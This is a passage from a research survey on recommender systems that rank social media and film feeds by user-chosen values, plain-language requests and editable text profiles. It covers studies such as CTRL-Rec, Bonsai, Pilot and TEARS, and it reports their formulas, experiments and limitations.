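Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used these 19 values to reorder people's own X feeds. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, reads a post's text, images and links. Its instructions contain definitions of all the values and two posts that the researchers scored by hand. For each value it gives the post a score from 0 to 6, where 1 means that the post reflects the value a little and 6 means that it does so strongly. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system then puts the posts in order of this sum, called a dot product:

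s(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ rᵥ(i)

Here rᵥ(i) is the score of post i on value v, and wᵥ is the user's weight for that value. The formula has the same form as an ordinary ranking score, but value scores replace the predicted actions, and the user, not the platform, sets the weights. Posts with equal sums stay in the order X gave them.

In the paper's example, Jeanne gives self-transcendence values a weight of 1 and self-enhancement values a weight of −1, while Jeff does the reverse. A post that scores 6 on caring gets 6 for Jeanne and −6 for Jeff. The table adds three invented posts, one of which expresses values from both sides of the circle.

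| Post | Caring | Achievement | Jeanne | Jeff | Jeanne, with achievement at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick friend | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| A nurse celebrates a prize for her work with patients | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| A weather forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A founder announces record sales | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | 3 |

The nurse's post expresses both values strongly, but their effects on its ranking nearly cancel out, so it appears next to the weather forecast for both Jeanne and Jeff. If Jeanne decides she wants to hear about her colleagues' successes and raises her weight for achievement to 0.5, the post moves to the top.

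Because the system adds the scores, a post that moderately reflects several of a person's values can rank above one that strongly reflects a single value. A post that scores 3 each for caring, responsibility and equality would get 9 points from Jeanne, more than the neighbours' 6. People also can't use a sum to set conditions, such as wanting caring only in posts about politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people could make such requests in ordinary language.

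On this scale, a score of 0 can mean either that a post has nothing to do with a value or that it contradicts the value. A post mocking disabled people could get the same 0 for equality as a weather forecast, and giving equality a weight of 1 would not rank the post below the forecast. A negative weight would only push down posts that support equality.

### How well a model detects values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model predicted the average rating slightly better than an individual rater did. Its scores differed from the raters' mean by 0.95 points on average, while an individual rater's score differed from the mean of the others by 1.07 points. People did better on only three of the 19 values, including novelty and achievement.

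But predicting the average is of limited use if people disagree about what a post expresses. The ratings came from the *Whose Values?* study, in which 1,079 Americans rated a total of 5,211 posts after some training and a short test. One post was about how not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, which some saw in its reminder not to judge others too quickly.

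Across all posts, the average rank correlation between two people's scores for the 19 values was only 0.20. GPT-4o agreed with individuals even less, at 0.17, although in this test it had no scored examples to follow. This is compatible with the other result, because a model that stays close to the average makes small errors even if it misses the values a particular person sees in a post. Rank correlation also penalizes small differences heavily here. Most scores are 0, so a small change to one score can move many values up or down the order.

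Epstein and colleagues found that people disagreed most about whether posts expressed humility, caring and responsibility, and least about wealth, power and personal security. For eight of the values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Jeanne may therefore see caring in posts where the average rater does not.

Training GPT-4o on 600 posts with fairly consistent human ratings raised the correlation between its scores and individuals' ratings to 0.29. Adjusting the scores for each person raised the correlation to 0.33. To allow this adjustment, each person first answered 25 questions about how strongly a given post reflected a given value. The researchers chose pairs of posts and values on which earlier raters had disagreed. The answers gave the system a small user model of how each person interprets posts, separate from the weights that record what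 they want to see.

### Whether people recognise the result

Errors on single posts can partly cancel out over a whole screen. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by a value from X's own ranking. The 141 participants, all American X users, completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from their For You feeds. In each trial, the researchers made two lists of twenty from about 270 of a participant's posts. One list had the posts that X ranked highest, and the other had the posts that scored highest on a value the participant held strongly. The participant saw both lists without labels, read the value's name and definition, and picked the list that contained more of it. Each participant did this for four values.

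They picked the right list in 76.1% of 564 trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty-two people, or 37%, were right all four times, when guessing would produce about 6%. The results varied by value:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 100% |
| Lawfulness | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Equality | 55 | 89.1% |
| Independent thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% |
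| Independent actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Respect | 17 | 47.1% |

The highest and lowest figures come from few trials. For respect, wealth and novelty, the results were statistically no better than guessing. Respect here means avoiding upsetting or harming others, which may be hard to notice because it often means leaving things out of a post. Ranking by novelty or pleasure may change the feed less because X's own ranking already favours both.

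Few people care about only one value, so the researchers ran another experiment in which 250 people used sliders to set their own weights. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but most groups could move only a fixed number of them, from one to five, while the last group could move all 19. Participants adjusted their feed until it suited them, then tried to recognise the feed that used their settings in four comparisons with new posts.

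People were right 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more than one. Recognition did not clearly fall further as people changed more sliders. The researchers had planned to test for a steady decline and found no significant one; they compared one slider with several only in a later, exploratory analysis. They think recognition dropped because several values are harder to keep in mind than one. Summing the values may also contribute, since posts can reach the top for different reasons, leaving fewer of the twenty places for each value.

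The comparison feed also affects how often people recognise their own. In a repeat with 69 people, the alternative was a random shuffle of the same posts instead of X's ranking. People who could move all the sliders recognised their feed 69.4% of the time, up from 61.0% against X's ranking. X's ranking may already reflect some of what people ask for, which would make it harder to tell apart from their own feed.

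Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of the new feeds with X's order for the 47 people in the main experiment who could move every slider. The average rank correlation was only 0.06, so the method changed the order a great deal. By contrast, X's large cut to the weight on replies hardly changed the order of posts in Li and Gao's simulation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about 0, so the low correlation isn't evidence that the new feeds are better. The content of the feeds is more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's ranking, while the new rankings gave the largest boost to self-transcendence values such as caring and equality.

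### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, doubted that any single list of values would suit everyone. They gathered 145 values from six sources, including the catalogue by Stray and colleagues, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit communities value. They dropped those that a model can't judge from one post, such as "Diversity of Content", which left 111. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, which reduced the list to 78, including wisdom, equality, humour and spam.

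Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a person's For You feed on X. A smaller version of GPT-4o scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values the person has chosen, and the extension reorders the posts by the same kind of weighted sum. This takes five to ten seconds. When tested on 12 of the values, the model's scores were closer to the average human rating than an individual rater's were, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.61.

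Twelve people tried the extension in interviews, first with one of the six lists and then with the full library. Ten preferred the library, though they had already had some practice by the time they used it. Kolluri and colleagues then gave 44 people the library and 213 people a single list. Those with the library set weights for about half of its values on average, or nearly 40 each. They gave equality an average weight of 0.07, compared with 0.50 among people whose single list included it. Kolluri and colleagues think that people with the library could choose more precise values instead, such as "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy". Another possible reason is that they had less attention to give to each value.

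The library did fill some gaps. Of 84 people with a single list who named a value they couldn't find on it, 55 wanted one that the library included. Others wanted values related to wealth or to a particular identity, which the library lacked. Some of its entries describe content more than values, and Kolluri and colleagues warn that such entries could turn the library into a set of topic filters. Other entries are hard to judge from a post. For example, people in both groups wanted more accuracy, but a model that reads only the post can at best judge whether it looks accurate.

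The library's main drawback is that it does not record which values conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders also let people raise two opposing values, but the researchers report a weak tendency for people to raise neighbouring values together, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise their feeds. In the slider experiment, recognition was lower among people who changed more than one value, so a person who adjusts 40 may have little idea how each one affects the feed.

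### Whether the new feed is better

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat recognition as a minimum requirement, since settings mean little if people can't see their effect. But someone can correctly identify the feed with more caring and still prefer the other one, and neither experiment measured which feed people would rather read. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, did ask about preference when they tested feeds that people had described in words. After an interview with a language model, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their own first description. Asking people the same question about feeds ranked by values could show whether that ranking serves them better.

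The values people hold can also differ from the values they want to read about. Among people who could move all the sliders, the average correlation between their weights and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. Interviews with 13 other people suggest why it wasn't higher. One cared about nature but turned that slider down because discussions of it on Twitter brought out the worst in people. Another turned up the achievement slider to see posts about AI. A system that took its weights from the questionnaire would have shown the first person more of the discussions they wanted to avoid.

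A post that expresses a value does not necessarily promote it. One of the two hand-scored examples in GPT-4o's instructions is a post from a war zone about a child killed while carrying a white flag. The researchers gave it 6 for caring, 5 for equality and 3 for tolerance. If Jeanne gave each of these values a weight of 1, the post would score 14 and appear near the top of her feed. She might be glad to know about it, or she might have been hoping for posts about people looking after one another. Nor can anyone tell from the score whether the post will make its readers more caring or only more distressed. Researchers would have to measure its effect on readers, as they have done with feeds ranked for social goals such as less hostility between political parties.

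Some things people value depend on the whole feed. Kim and colleagues found that people building a news feed weighed the balance of perspectives across all the posts, and they recommend designs that work at that level and make conflicts between values visible. A sum that scores each post separately can't account for the whole feed, which is why Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out diversity. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that values correlate with political views, so people who promote only their own values may see fewer posts from the other side. To prevent anyone from completely muting an opposing value, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person's settings can depart from what is typical, which would protect variety by overriding some of the user's choices.

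Both systems can only reorder posts that X has already selected for engagement. If none of the 200 or so posts in a person's pool expresses achievement, a weight of 1 on achievement has no effect. Tests of these systems may therefore understate what a platform could do by using value scores during retrieval. The long-term effects are also unclear, because each person used the sliders in a single session. If people clicked on the posts that were ranked higher because of their values, X might start to retrieve more of them, but their other clicks could counteract this.

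*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension meant to counter that drift on YouTube Shorts. The extension prompts people to reflect on their preferences as they watch, inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing so that YouTube's own recommender learns what they asked for. In a 10-day study with 15 people, participants wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in its feeds, compared with 20.3% for a version that left users to update their preferences and start the simulation themselves. People with the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others hardly ever did. The preferences could be as simple as more science facts or fewer video games, so the study doesn't show that the approach would work for a value such as tolerance, which people find harder to identify in a post.

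## Steering recommendations with requests in plain language

CTRL-Rec, which Carroll and colleagues tested on films, lets people type what they want in their own words. Their request can affect both which items the system retrieves and how it orders them. Value sliders, by contrast, offer only the values a designer has listed, and they only reorder posts X has already selected.

### A request as one more signal

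A language model can read a user's request for "long videos about old machines, no shouting" and judge how well a post fits it. But a platform with a billion posts would need a billion such judgements for every request. CTRL-Rec avoids this by using the language model only in training, to produce judgements that faster models learn to imitate.

For the film version, the researchers used MovieLens data on about 87,000 films. One language model wrote a summary of each film, and another invented requests of ten kinds, including passing moods, lasting rules and comparisons with a known film. A third model rated how well randomly chosen films fitted the requests, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers averaged over the model's uncertainty, so if it gave even odds to a 4 and a 5, they recorded 4.5. They then trained two embedding models, f and g, on 220,000 of these examples:

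v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Here v is how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the request r. The model f turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and g turns the item into a list of the same length. The dot is the dot product, which ordinary retrieval also uses to match people with posts. Suppose Ruth types "sport, for a change" and f produces (0.1, 0.9). If g gives the clock post (0.8, 0.2) and the football transfer post (0.1, 0.9), their scores are 0.26 and 0.82, so the football post now ranks above the clock post, reversing the order based on her viewing history.

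Only f takes the request as input, so the system can run g on every item in advance and store the results. A new request then requires one run of f followed by a large but simple multiplication. For ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least a hundred million times more efficient than running the language model on each item.

Retrieval can use the request for the same reason. It already compares a list of numbers for the person with a stored list for every item, and it can compare the request's list in the same way. If Ruth has never watched sport, a search based on her history may find no sports posts, but one based on her request would find some. This method is fast, but f and g never process the request and the item together, so they may miss a detail that the language model would have caught. The film tests also ranked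 the whole catalogue, which is tiny compared with the number of posts on a social network.

CTRL-Rec adds the prediction to the ordinary ranking score:

score(u, i, r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_control v(u, i, r)

The sum is the usual one over clicks, likes and other signals (each fₖ is a signal, unrelated to the embedding model f). The weight w_control sets how much the request counts. The platform could choose this weight or let the user choose it.

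In practice, adding the two scores directly worked worse than ranking all the films by each score and combining the ranks. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because the two sets of scores are spread out differently between 0 and 1. Four invented films show the problem, with equal weights for engagement and the request:

| Film | Engagement score (rank) | Request score (rank) | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
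|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 (1) | 0.10 (4) | 0.14 | 5 |
| B | 0.03 (2) | 0.88 (2) | 0.91 | 4 |
| C | 0.01 (4) | 0.92 (1) | 0.93 | 5 |
| D | 0.02 (3) | 0.30 (3) | 0.32 | 6 |

When the scores are added, C comes first, because the engagement scores differ so little that the request scores almost entirely determine the order. When the ranks are added instead, B comes first with the lowest total, because it ranks well on both. But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. B is one place below C and one place above D in the request ranking, although it fits the request nearly as well as C and far better than D.

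Both methods weigh a request against engagement. Someone who types "Never recommend me war movies" has stated a rule, but a war film with a high enough engagement score could still be recommended if w_control is low. Carroll and colleagues mention an alternative, filtering out items below a threshold, which would suit this kind of request better.

### Tests with simulated users and film fans

Carroll and colleagues tested how far requests can move a set of recommendations. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second's. One version of the test used only filters for genre and decade, like those on the film-rating site Letterboxd. In the other, a language model simulated the user. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times.

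Filters alone closed most of the distance between very different lists. Requests closed about 30% of the remaining distance for the most similar pairs and up to 45% for less similar ones. However, the simulated user could see the list it was aiming for, which a real user usually wouldn't have, and the researchers kept the best of its attempts.

The researchers then recruited 19 Letterboxd users, who spent eight minutes looking for films using only the filters and eight minutes using both the filters and typed requests. The first four measures below are ratings from 1 to 7, and the last two are shares of the recommended films.

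| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Easy to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort needed | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that people gained control without any loss of engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest loss. Marking a film "Interested" also doesn't mean that someone will watch it.

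The study used a w_control of 0.995. The paper describes its method as an interpolation, which suggests that this is the share given to the request. If so, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. The participants were therefore testing a system that followed requests almost exclusively, and their ratings provide little evidence about how to balance requests against behaviour in a feed that people open every day.

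Films are also an easy case. Most films in the dataset are well known, and their summaries covered plot, tone, critical reception and possibly upsetting content, whereas a social media post may be a dozen words long. The participants were film enthusiasts with an average age of 27, some of them the researchers' personal contacts. They probably had more practice than most people at describing what they like. Still, one preferred to leave her request vague because she didn't want to get only what she had asked for.

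### From a description to a feed

A film request may serve for one evening, while a description of a feed has to work for posts that nobody has written yet. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, built a tool that turns such a description into a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. If Ruth asks for clock repair and the history of machines, without election news, Bonsai takes four steps:

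1. A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and drafts a list of what to include and what to limit. Ruth can edit all of it.
2. Bonsai collects posts from those sources. It starts with up to 100 from each, going back four days, and looks for new ones every half hour.
3. The model scores every post from 0 to 10 against her list. Posts she would strongly prefer get at least 8, those she wants less often get 1 or 2, and a score of 0 removes the post.
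4. Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, with the emphasis that Ruth chooses. It combines ranks, as CTRL-Rec does.

This process doesn't predict what Ruth will click. One participant found that liberating, because they could like or reply to a post without worrying about how it would affect their feed. But the third step requires a language model to read every post for every feed. El Malki and colleagues consider this too expensive for a large platform and suggest computing embeddings in advance, as CTRL-Rec does.

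Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the instructions used to create them, and judged that 70% of the posts were relevant, 16% were irrelevant and another 7% should have been excluded. Like the outside judges in early retrieval experiments, the annotators could check whether a post matched the words of a request but not whether the person wanted it.

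The users' own experiences were more mixed. Four worked hard on their feeds and thought it was worthwhile, and five made a few edits and were content. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one.

Some people had trouble describing what they wanted. One couldn't describe their sense of humour, and another wanted to exclude posts that promoted software tools but weren't quite advertisements. A third said they could recognise a good feed more easily than describe one. Several thought it would help to give examples of posts they liked, as users of Rocchio's relevance feedback did in the 1960s.

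Others knew what they wanted but were uncomfortable writing it down. One participant wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to ask because the people living through it could not ignore it. Another felt bad about writing rules that would create an echo chamber, though they admitted that their ordinary behaviour already created one. People may therefore not ask to see less of something, even if they would happily scroll past it.

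### Filling the gaps in a request

People also leave preferences out of their requests because they don't think of them. Popowski and colleagues call this the articulation gap. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered whether they want sarcasm, or jokes about the news. Librarians have long dealt with the same problem by treating a reader's first question as provisional and asking follow-up questions.

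In Popowski and colleagues' system, a language model conducts a similar interview in three stages. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what the posts should be like, such as their tone or level of detail. It offers examples with its questions, and the person marks each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then writes a detailed description, which the system uses to select and rank posts.

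The questions could be simple. One person had asked for sports scores and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they followed, they named three American leagues and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was, and the interviewer learned it was north-east Ohio.

The experiment's 400 participants each first wrote a description of a feed without help. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description after reading advice on what to cover, such as the feed's purpose and what to avoid. Each participant then compared the two resulting feeds.

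| Preference | After the interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

Written advice made little difference, and many people in that group could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The interview changed feeds more, and people welcomed the change more often than not, but it barely changed the share of people who preferred their first attempt. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feeds.

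Some people who preferred the first feed found the one produced after the interview repetitive. The interview can collect so many conditions that few posts meet them all, and the posts that do may miss the main point. One person had asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions but got less of it after the interview. The system chose from at most 20,000 posts, so a larger pool might reduce this problem.

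The interview also seemed to change people's standards. Interviewed participants rated their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because they now knew what was missing. Participants often adopted the model's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues accept that preferences partly form during the conversation, so the resulting description may include wishes the person would not have had without the interviewer. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers. Each person saw the feeds only once, so the study couldn't measure whether the new preferences lasted.

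An interview still depends on people having some idea of the feed they want. Xie and Qi studied "vague intent", when people are bored with their feed but can't say what should replace it. They gave 28 people feeds of posts from the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, with about 80% of the posts in two or three categories. Half the participants had a chat box that asked how it could help. For the other half, the system described their feed, noted anything unusual they had paused on, and offered a few options to click, such as fewer food posts or a surprise.

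People who got the options looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post and typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 4.1 categories and 73 characters for those with the chat box. Half the people with the chat box did not open it in the first five minutes, and most of them later said they hadn't known what to say. People with the options explored more widely partly because the system suggested new categories itself. But people did not feel significantly less in control when the system started the exchange, and they rated its discoveries as more welcome surprises.

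Barua and colleagues built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that expands a short preference, such as "scientific fun facts", into a list of what might count. It then asks the viewer about borderline videos as they appear, so the viewer doesn't have to foresee them. If the viewer says that a video about human culture counts, the extension adds this to the list.

### Buttons, rules and sentences

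Typed requests will usually have to work alongside other controls. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) compared three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, each of which included nearly everything in the one before. An earlier study with seven people had tested keyword and author rules, and participants repeatedly struggled to express what they meant as keywords. One wanted less politics but could find no keywords that covered it, and lowered the ranking of certain authors instead.

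Ten people then tried all three sets in a session of about 75 minutes. The ranking method stayed the same throughout. The last three columns show how many of the ten agreed with each statement.

| Controls | Changes were predictable | Trusted the system's interpretation | Controls interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference buttons on each post | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Also keyword and author rules, typed requests and a visible list of preferences | 6 | 6 | 3 |
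| Also matching by meaning, numerical weights, topic labels on posts, explanations and an undo history | 7 | 9 | 5 |

These differences are small and come from ten people, most of whom worked or studied in science and technology. All of them used the buttons first. Their comments while using the controls are more informative.

The buttons recorded whether someone liked a post but not why. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. It misinterpreted at least one reaction this way for seven of the ten people.

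Typed requests did not necessarily solve the problem, because Pilot's language model turned them into rules instead of judging the posts itself. With the second set of controls, a person who asked for academic papers was offered the keyword "academic", which few papers contain. Subtle requests can therefore become crude rules. Bonsai keeps more of a request's meaning because its model processes each post together with the person's instructions.

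The third set of controls allowed matching by meaning, but participants got more from the topic labels. If a post mentioned both Elon Musk and podcasts, they could ask for more of one and less of the other without thinking of a word. When people had all the controls, nine still used the buttons but only four typed a request, mostly because the others had already got what they wanted in other ways. Four people found a simpler set more demanding because they had to spend time correcting its mistakes.

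Six participants set a general direction with the broader controls, then used the buttons for small corrections while reading. This can later create what Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt", the work of clearing out old reactions and rules that together no longer reflect what the person wants. One participant expected to spoil their feed with quick reactions and return every couple of days to fix it.

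### Requests that remain hard

Six of the ten people in the Pilot study wanted more variety, a better balance or an occasional surprise, and none of the controls let them ask for it. One wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. CTRL-Rec and Popowski and colleagues' system also lack a way to control the mix, because they score one item at a time. Suppose Ruth asks for half clocks and half local news, and clock posts score about 0.8 while local news scores about 0.7. Even if each score is reasonable, the first twenty posts could all be about clocks. A later step could split her request in two and alternate between posts that match each part, but the system would first have to detect that she was asking for a proportion. None of these studies tested such a step.

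Requests that depend on time are difficult for a different reason. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want political content after 8pm. The embedding model can act on this only if its information about the user includes the time, and the system would have to run the model again at 8pm. The importance of recency can also vary by subject. One participant in the first Pilot study wanted recent news but didn't care how old posts about books and art were, which a single recency setting can't express.

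Many requests depend on information that the recommended items don't contain. One Bonsai user asked for people in their area and for new accounts followed by the people they already followed. Bonsai had no location data and couldn't suggest accounts based on who followed them, but it produced a feed anyway without making clear that it couldn't meet the request. Participants in both the Bonsai and Pilot studies wanted trustworthy sources, but a post's wording is weak evidence that its source is trustworthy.

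Requests about values raise the same problem. If someone asks for "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", a model can often judge from the text whether a post is respectful, but whether its perspective is different depends on the reader. In the film experiments, the language model rated how well a film matched the request. The same political post might challenge one person and agree with another, so here the model would also need information about the reader's views. Honesty is even harder to judge. If Ruth asks for honest videos about restoration, a man who damages a good clock so that he can film himself repairing it may use the same description as someone who found the clock broken. To tell them apart, the system would need evidence from outside the post, such as a report from someone who had seen the clock beforehand.

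## User profiles written as editable text

A typed request covers only one evening or one feed, so a recommender also needs a lasting description of the user. Radlinski and colleagues, then all at Google, wanted that description to be a short profile in ordinary sentences. The system would rank items from this text alone, so users could read and change all the information it had about their tastes.

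The proposed system would first turn someone's ratings, reviews or viewing history into a summary below a fixed length, then rank items using only that summary. Kay's scrutable models, by contrast, kept the evidence behind each conclusion for applications to use. A longer summary can describe more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check.

Radlinski and colleagues imagine a viewer who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover*. According to the first summary, the viewer likes prison films and dislikes romantic comedies, so the system suggests *The Green Mile* and another prison film. The viewer then rewrites the summary to say they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies, and the new list includes *Roman Holiday*. The viewer could not have expressed that difference by giving *The Hangover* a low rating.

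A profile also has to cover unrelated interests. Someone whose profile mentions comedy and space will accept films that match either interest, whereas someone searching for funny films about space wants both. Radlinski and colleagues tested only the simpler case, giving one-line descriptions to LaMDA, a Google language model. For funny films about space exploration, it suggested *Spaceballs* and *The Martian*, among others. It also recommended *Se7en*, falsely claiming that the film reveals its killer at the beginning.

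A written summary that accurately describes a user's viewing may not be one the user would endorse, and if the user rewrites it, it may predict their viewing less well.

### An accurate profile that edits barely steered

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender of this kind, built from film and television reviews by 4,811 Amazon users and hotel reviews by 9,765 TripAdvisor users. For each person, the software picked the five features that mattered most in their reviews, such as a hotel's pool. A language model turned a sample of those reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words). A smaller model, GPT-2, then learned to predict the person's rating of an item, from 1 to 5, using only the profile and the item's title.

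It did this about as well as matrix factorisation, the embedding method most popular with MovieLens users. Its typical error was 0.94 points on the Amazon data, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorisation, and 0.80 on the TripAdvisor data, compared with 0.79.

Ramos and colleagues then simulated edits by taking 200 people whose profiles didn't mention a particular feature and having a language model add a liking for it. They ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature, and its share of the top ten rose in every sample. Dislikes were harder to add because the model had learned from few negative preferences, as the average rating in both datasets was 4 out of 5.

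In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (September 2026), Mamie and van den Bergh obtained nearly the same accuracy but a very different result when they edited a profile. They wrote a profile for someone who likes romantic comedies, changed it to describe a fan of crime and mystery, and compared the predicted ratings of 330 items. The predictions rose by 0.06 for romance, 0.07 for action and 0.09 for crime, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant. Crime items moved up about four places on average, but romance still had the highest average rating.

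The reason becomes clearer if a predicted rating is split into three parts:

rating(u, i) = a(u) + b(i) + c(u, i)

Here a(u) is how generously user u seems to rate things, b(i) is how much people in general like item i, and c(u, i) is how well the user and the item match. Changing a(u) raises or lowers all of a user's predicted ratings equally, so it can't change the order of the items. Only c(u, i) can put crime first for one person and romance first for another. It accounted for 16% of the variation in the model's predictions, and 4% when the model saw titles without descriptions. Editing the profile therefore mostly changed a(u).

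Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data. Every example was an item the person had chosen and reviewed, so the data never paired a romance fan with a crime film they had avoided. The model could predict ratings well by learning which people give high ratings and which items their reviewers tend to like. The usual accuracy test has the same weakness, since the model ranks only items that the person reviewed.

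They therefore ran a harder test. For each of 200 people, they mixed one item the person had liked with 99 the person had never reviewed, and recorded the liked item's percentile rank, where 1 is the top of the list and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Method | Average percentile of the liked item |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation trained to rank | 0.81 |
| Most popular items first | 0.70 |
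| Matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings | 0.55 |
| Text profile and title | 0.54 |
| Text profile, title and description | 0.51 |

The two edit tests are not directly comparable, because the reproduction used edits from one invented reader, while Ramos and colleagues edited 200 profiles. But the table suggests a general problem, which is that an edit has little personalisation to change if the model can barely distinguish items a person liked from items they never reviewed. Matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings did almost as badly, so the problem seems to be the training objective rather than the use of text. Mamie and van den Bergh recommend training the profile model to rank items, using examples that include items the person did not choose.

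### Blending the text with behaviour

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, kept a conventional embedding and combined it with a readable summary. A language model writes about 170 words based on up to 50 of a person's ratings. One network turns the summary into a list of numbers, another turns the ratings into a list of the same length, and the system blends them:

z = α z_text + (1 − α) z_ratings

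The setting α ranges from 0, which uses only the ratings, to 1, which uses only the text. Training brings a person's two lists close together so that blending them is meaningful.

Suppose Ruth's history gives (0.9, 0.1), as in the earlier example, and she replaces her summary with "more football", which becomes (0.1, 0.9). At α = 0.25 the blend is (0.7, 0.3). Using the simple matching from before, the clock post scores 0.62 and the football transfer post 0.34. At α = 0.75 the blend is (0.3, 0.7), and the football post scores 0.66 to the clock post's 0.38. The value of α therefore determines whether Ruth's edit outweighs her history.

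The next table shows how much accuracy a recommender loses by using text profiles. Each figure is roughly the share of the items a person later rated highly that appeared in their top twenty recommendations.

| Data | Ratings only | Text only, trained separately | Text only, trained alongside ratings | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Netflix films | 0.515 | 0.465 | 0.483 | 0.518 |
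| Goodbooks books | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.173 |

The method in the second column is closest to what Radlinski and colleagues proposed, and it performs worst on all three datasets. Training the text alongside the ratings recovers some of the loss, and blending recovers all of it. This gives a company a reason to keep a hidden embedding even if it also offers a readable profile.

Penaloza and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated edit. In the first, a language model swapped a person's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary, and the recommendations changed to match, more strongly as α rose. In the second, the model replaced one sentence with a brief description of the plot or themes of an item ranked between 100th and 500th, and the item typically rose by tens of places. The third used a short instruction such as "More action movies" with α at 0.5, and this also worked.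 No real users took part, and in the second test the model wrote each edit with a particular item in mind, which someone looking for something new could not do.

Asking for less of something was harder, because mentioning a genre raised it in the recommendations. "Less football" and "more football" are both about football, so they may produce similar lists of numbers. Penaloza and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the numbers for the text from those for the ratings. For Ruth, half of (0.9, 0.1) − (0.1, 0.9) is (0.4, −0.4), which gives the clock post 0.24 and the football post −0.32. Rocchio's formula had subtracted rejected documents in much the same way. But the system must first recognise that the request is negative, and it would need to split up a summary that mixes likes and dislikes.

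In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a wider test of edits. They used 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", as features and measured the probability that a film with a given feature would rank above one without it. When a profile was edited to request less of a feature, a ranker based on embeddings raised this probability by 4.7 percentage points. A language model that scored each film lowered it, but only by 2.7 points.

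Genres were easier to steer than content warnings, and asking to avoid films where the dog dies had almost no effect. The model had only titles and short descriptions, which rarely mention such details. When Zhou and colleagues noted whether the warning applied to each film, the average effect of asking to avoid films with a given warning rose from 1.7 to 17.2 points. Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because the old text no longer contradicted the new request.

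### From a displayed interest to a stored correction

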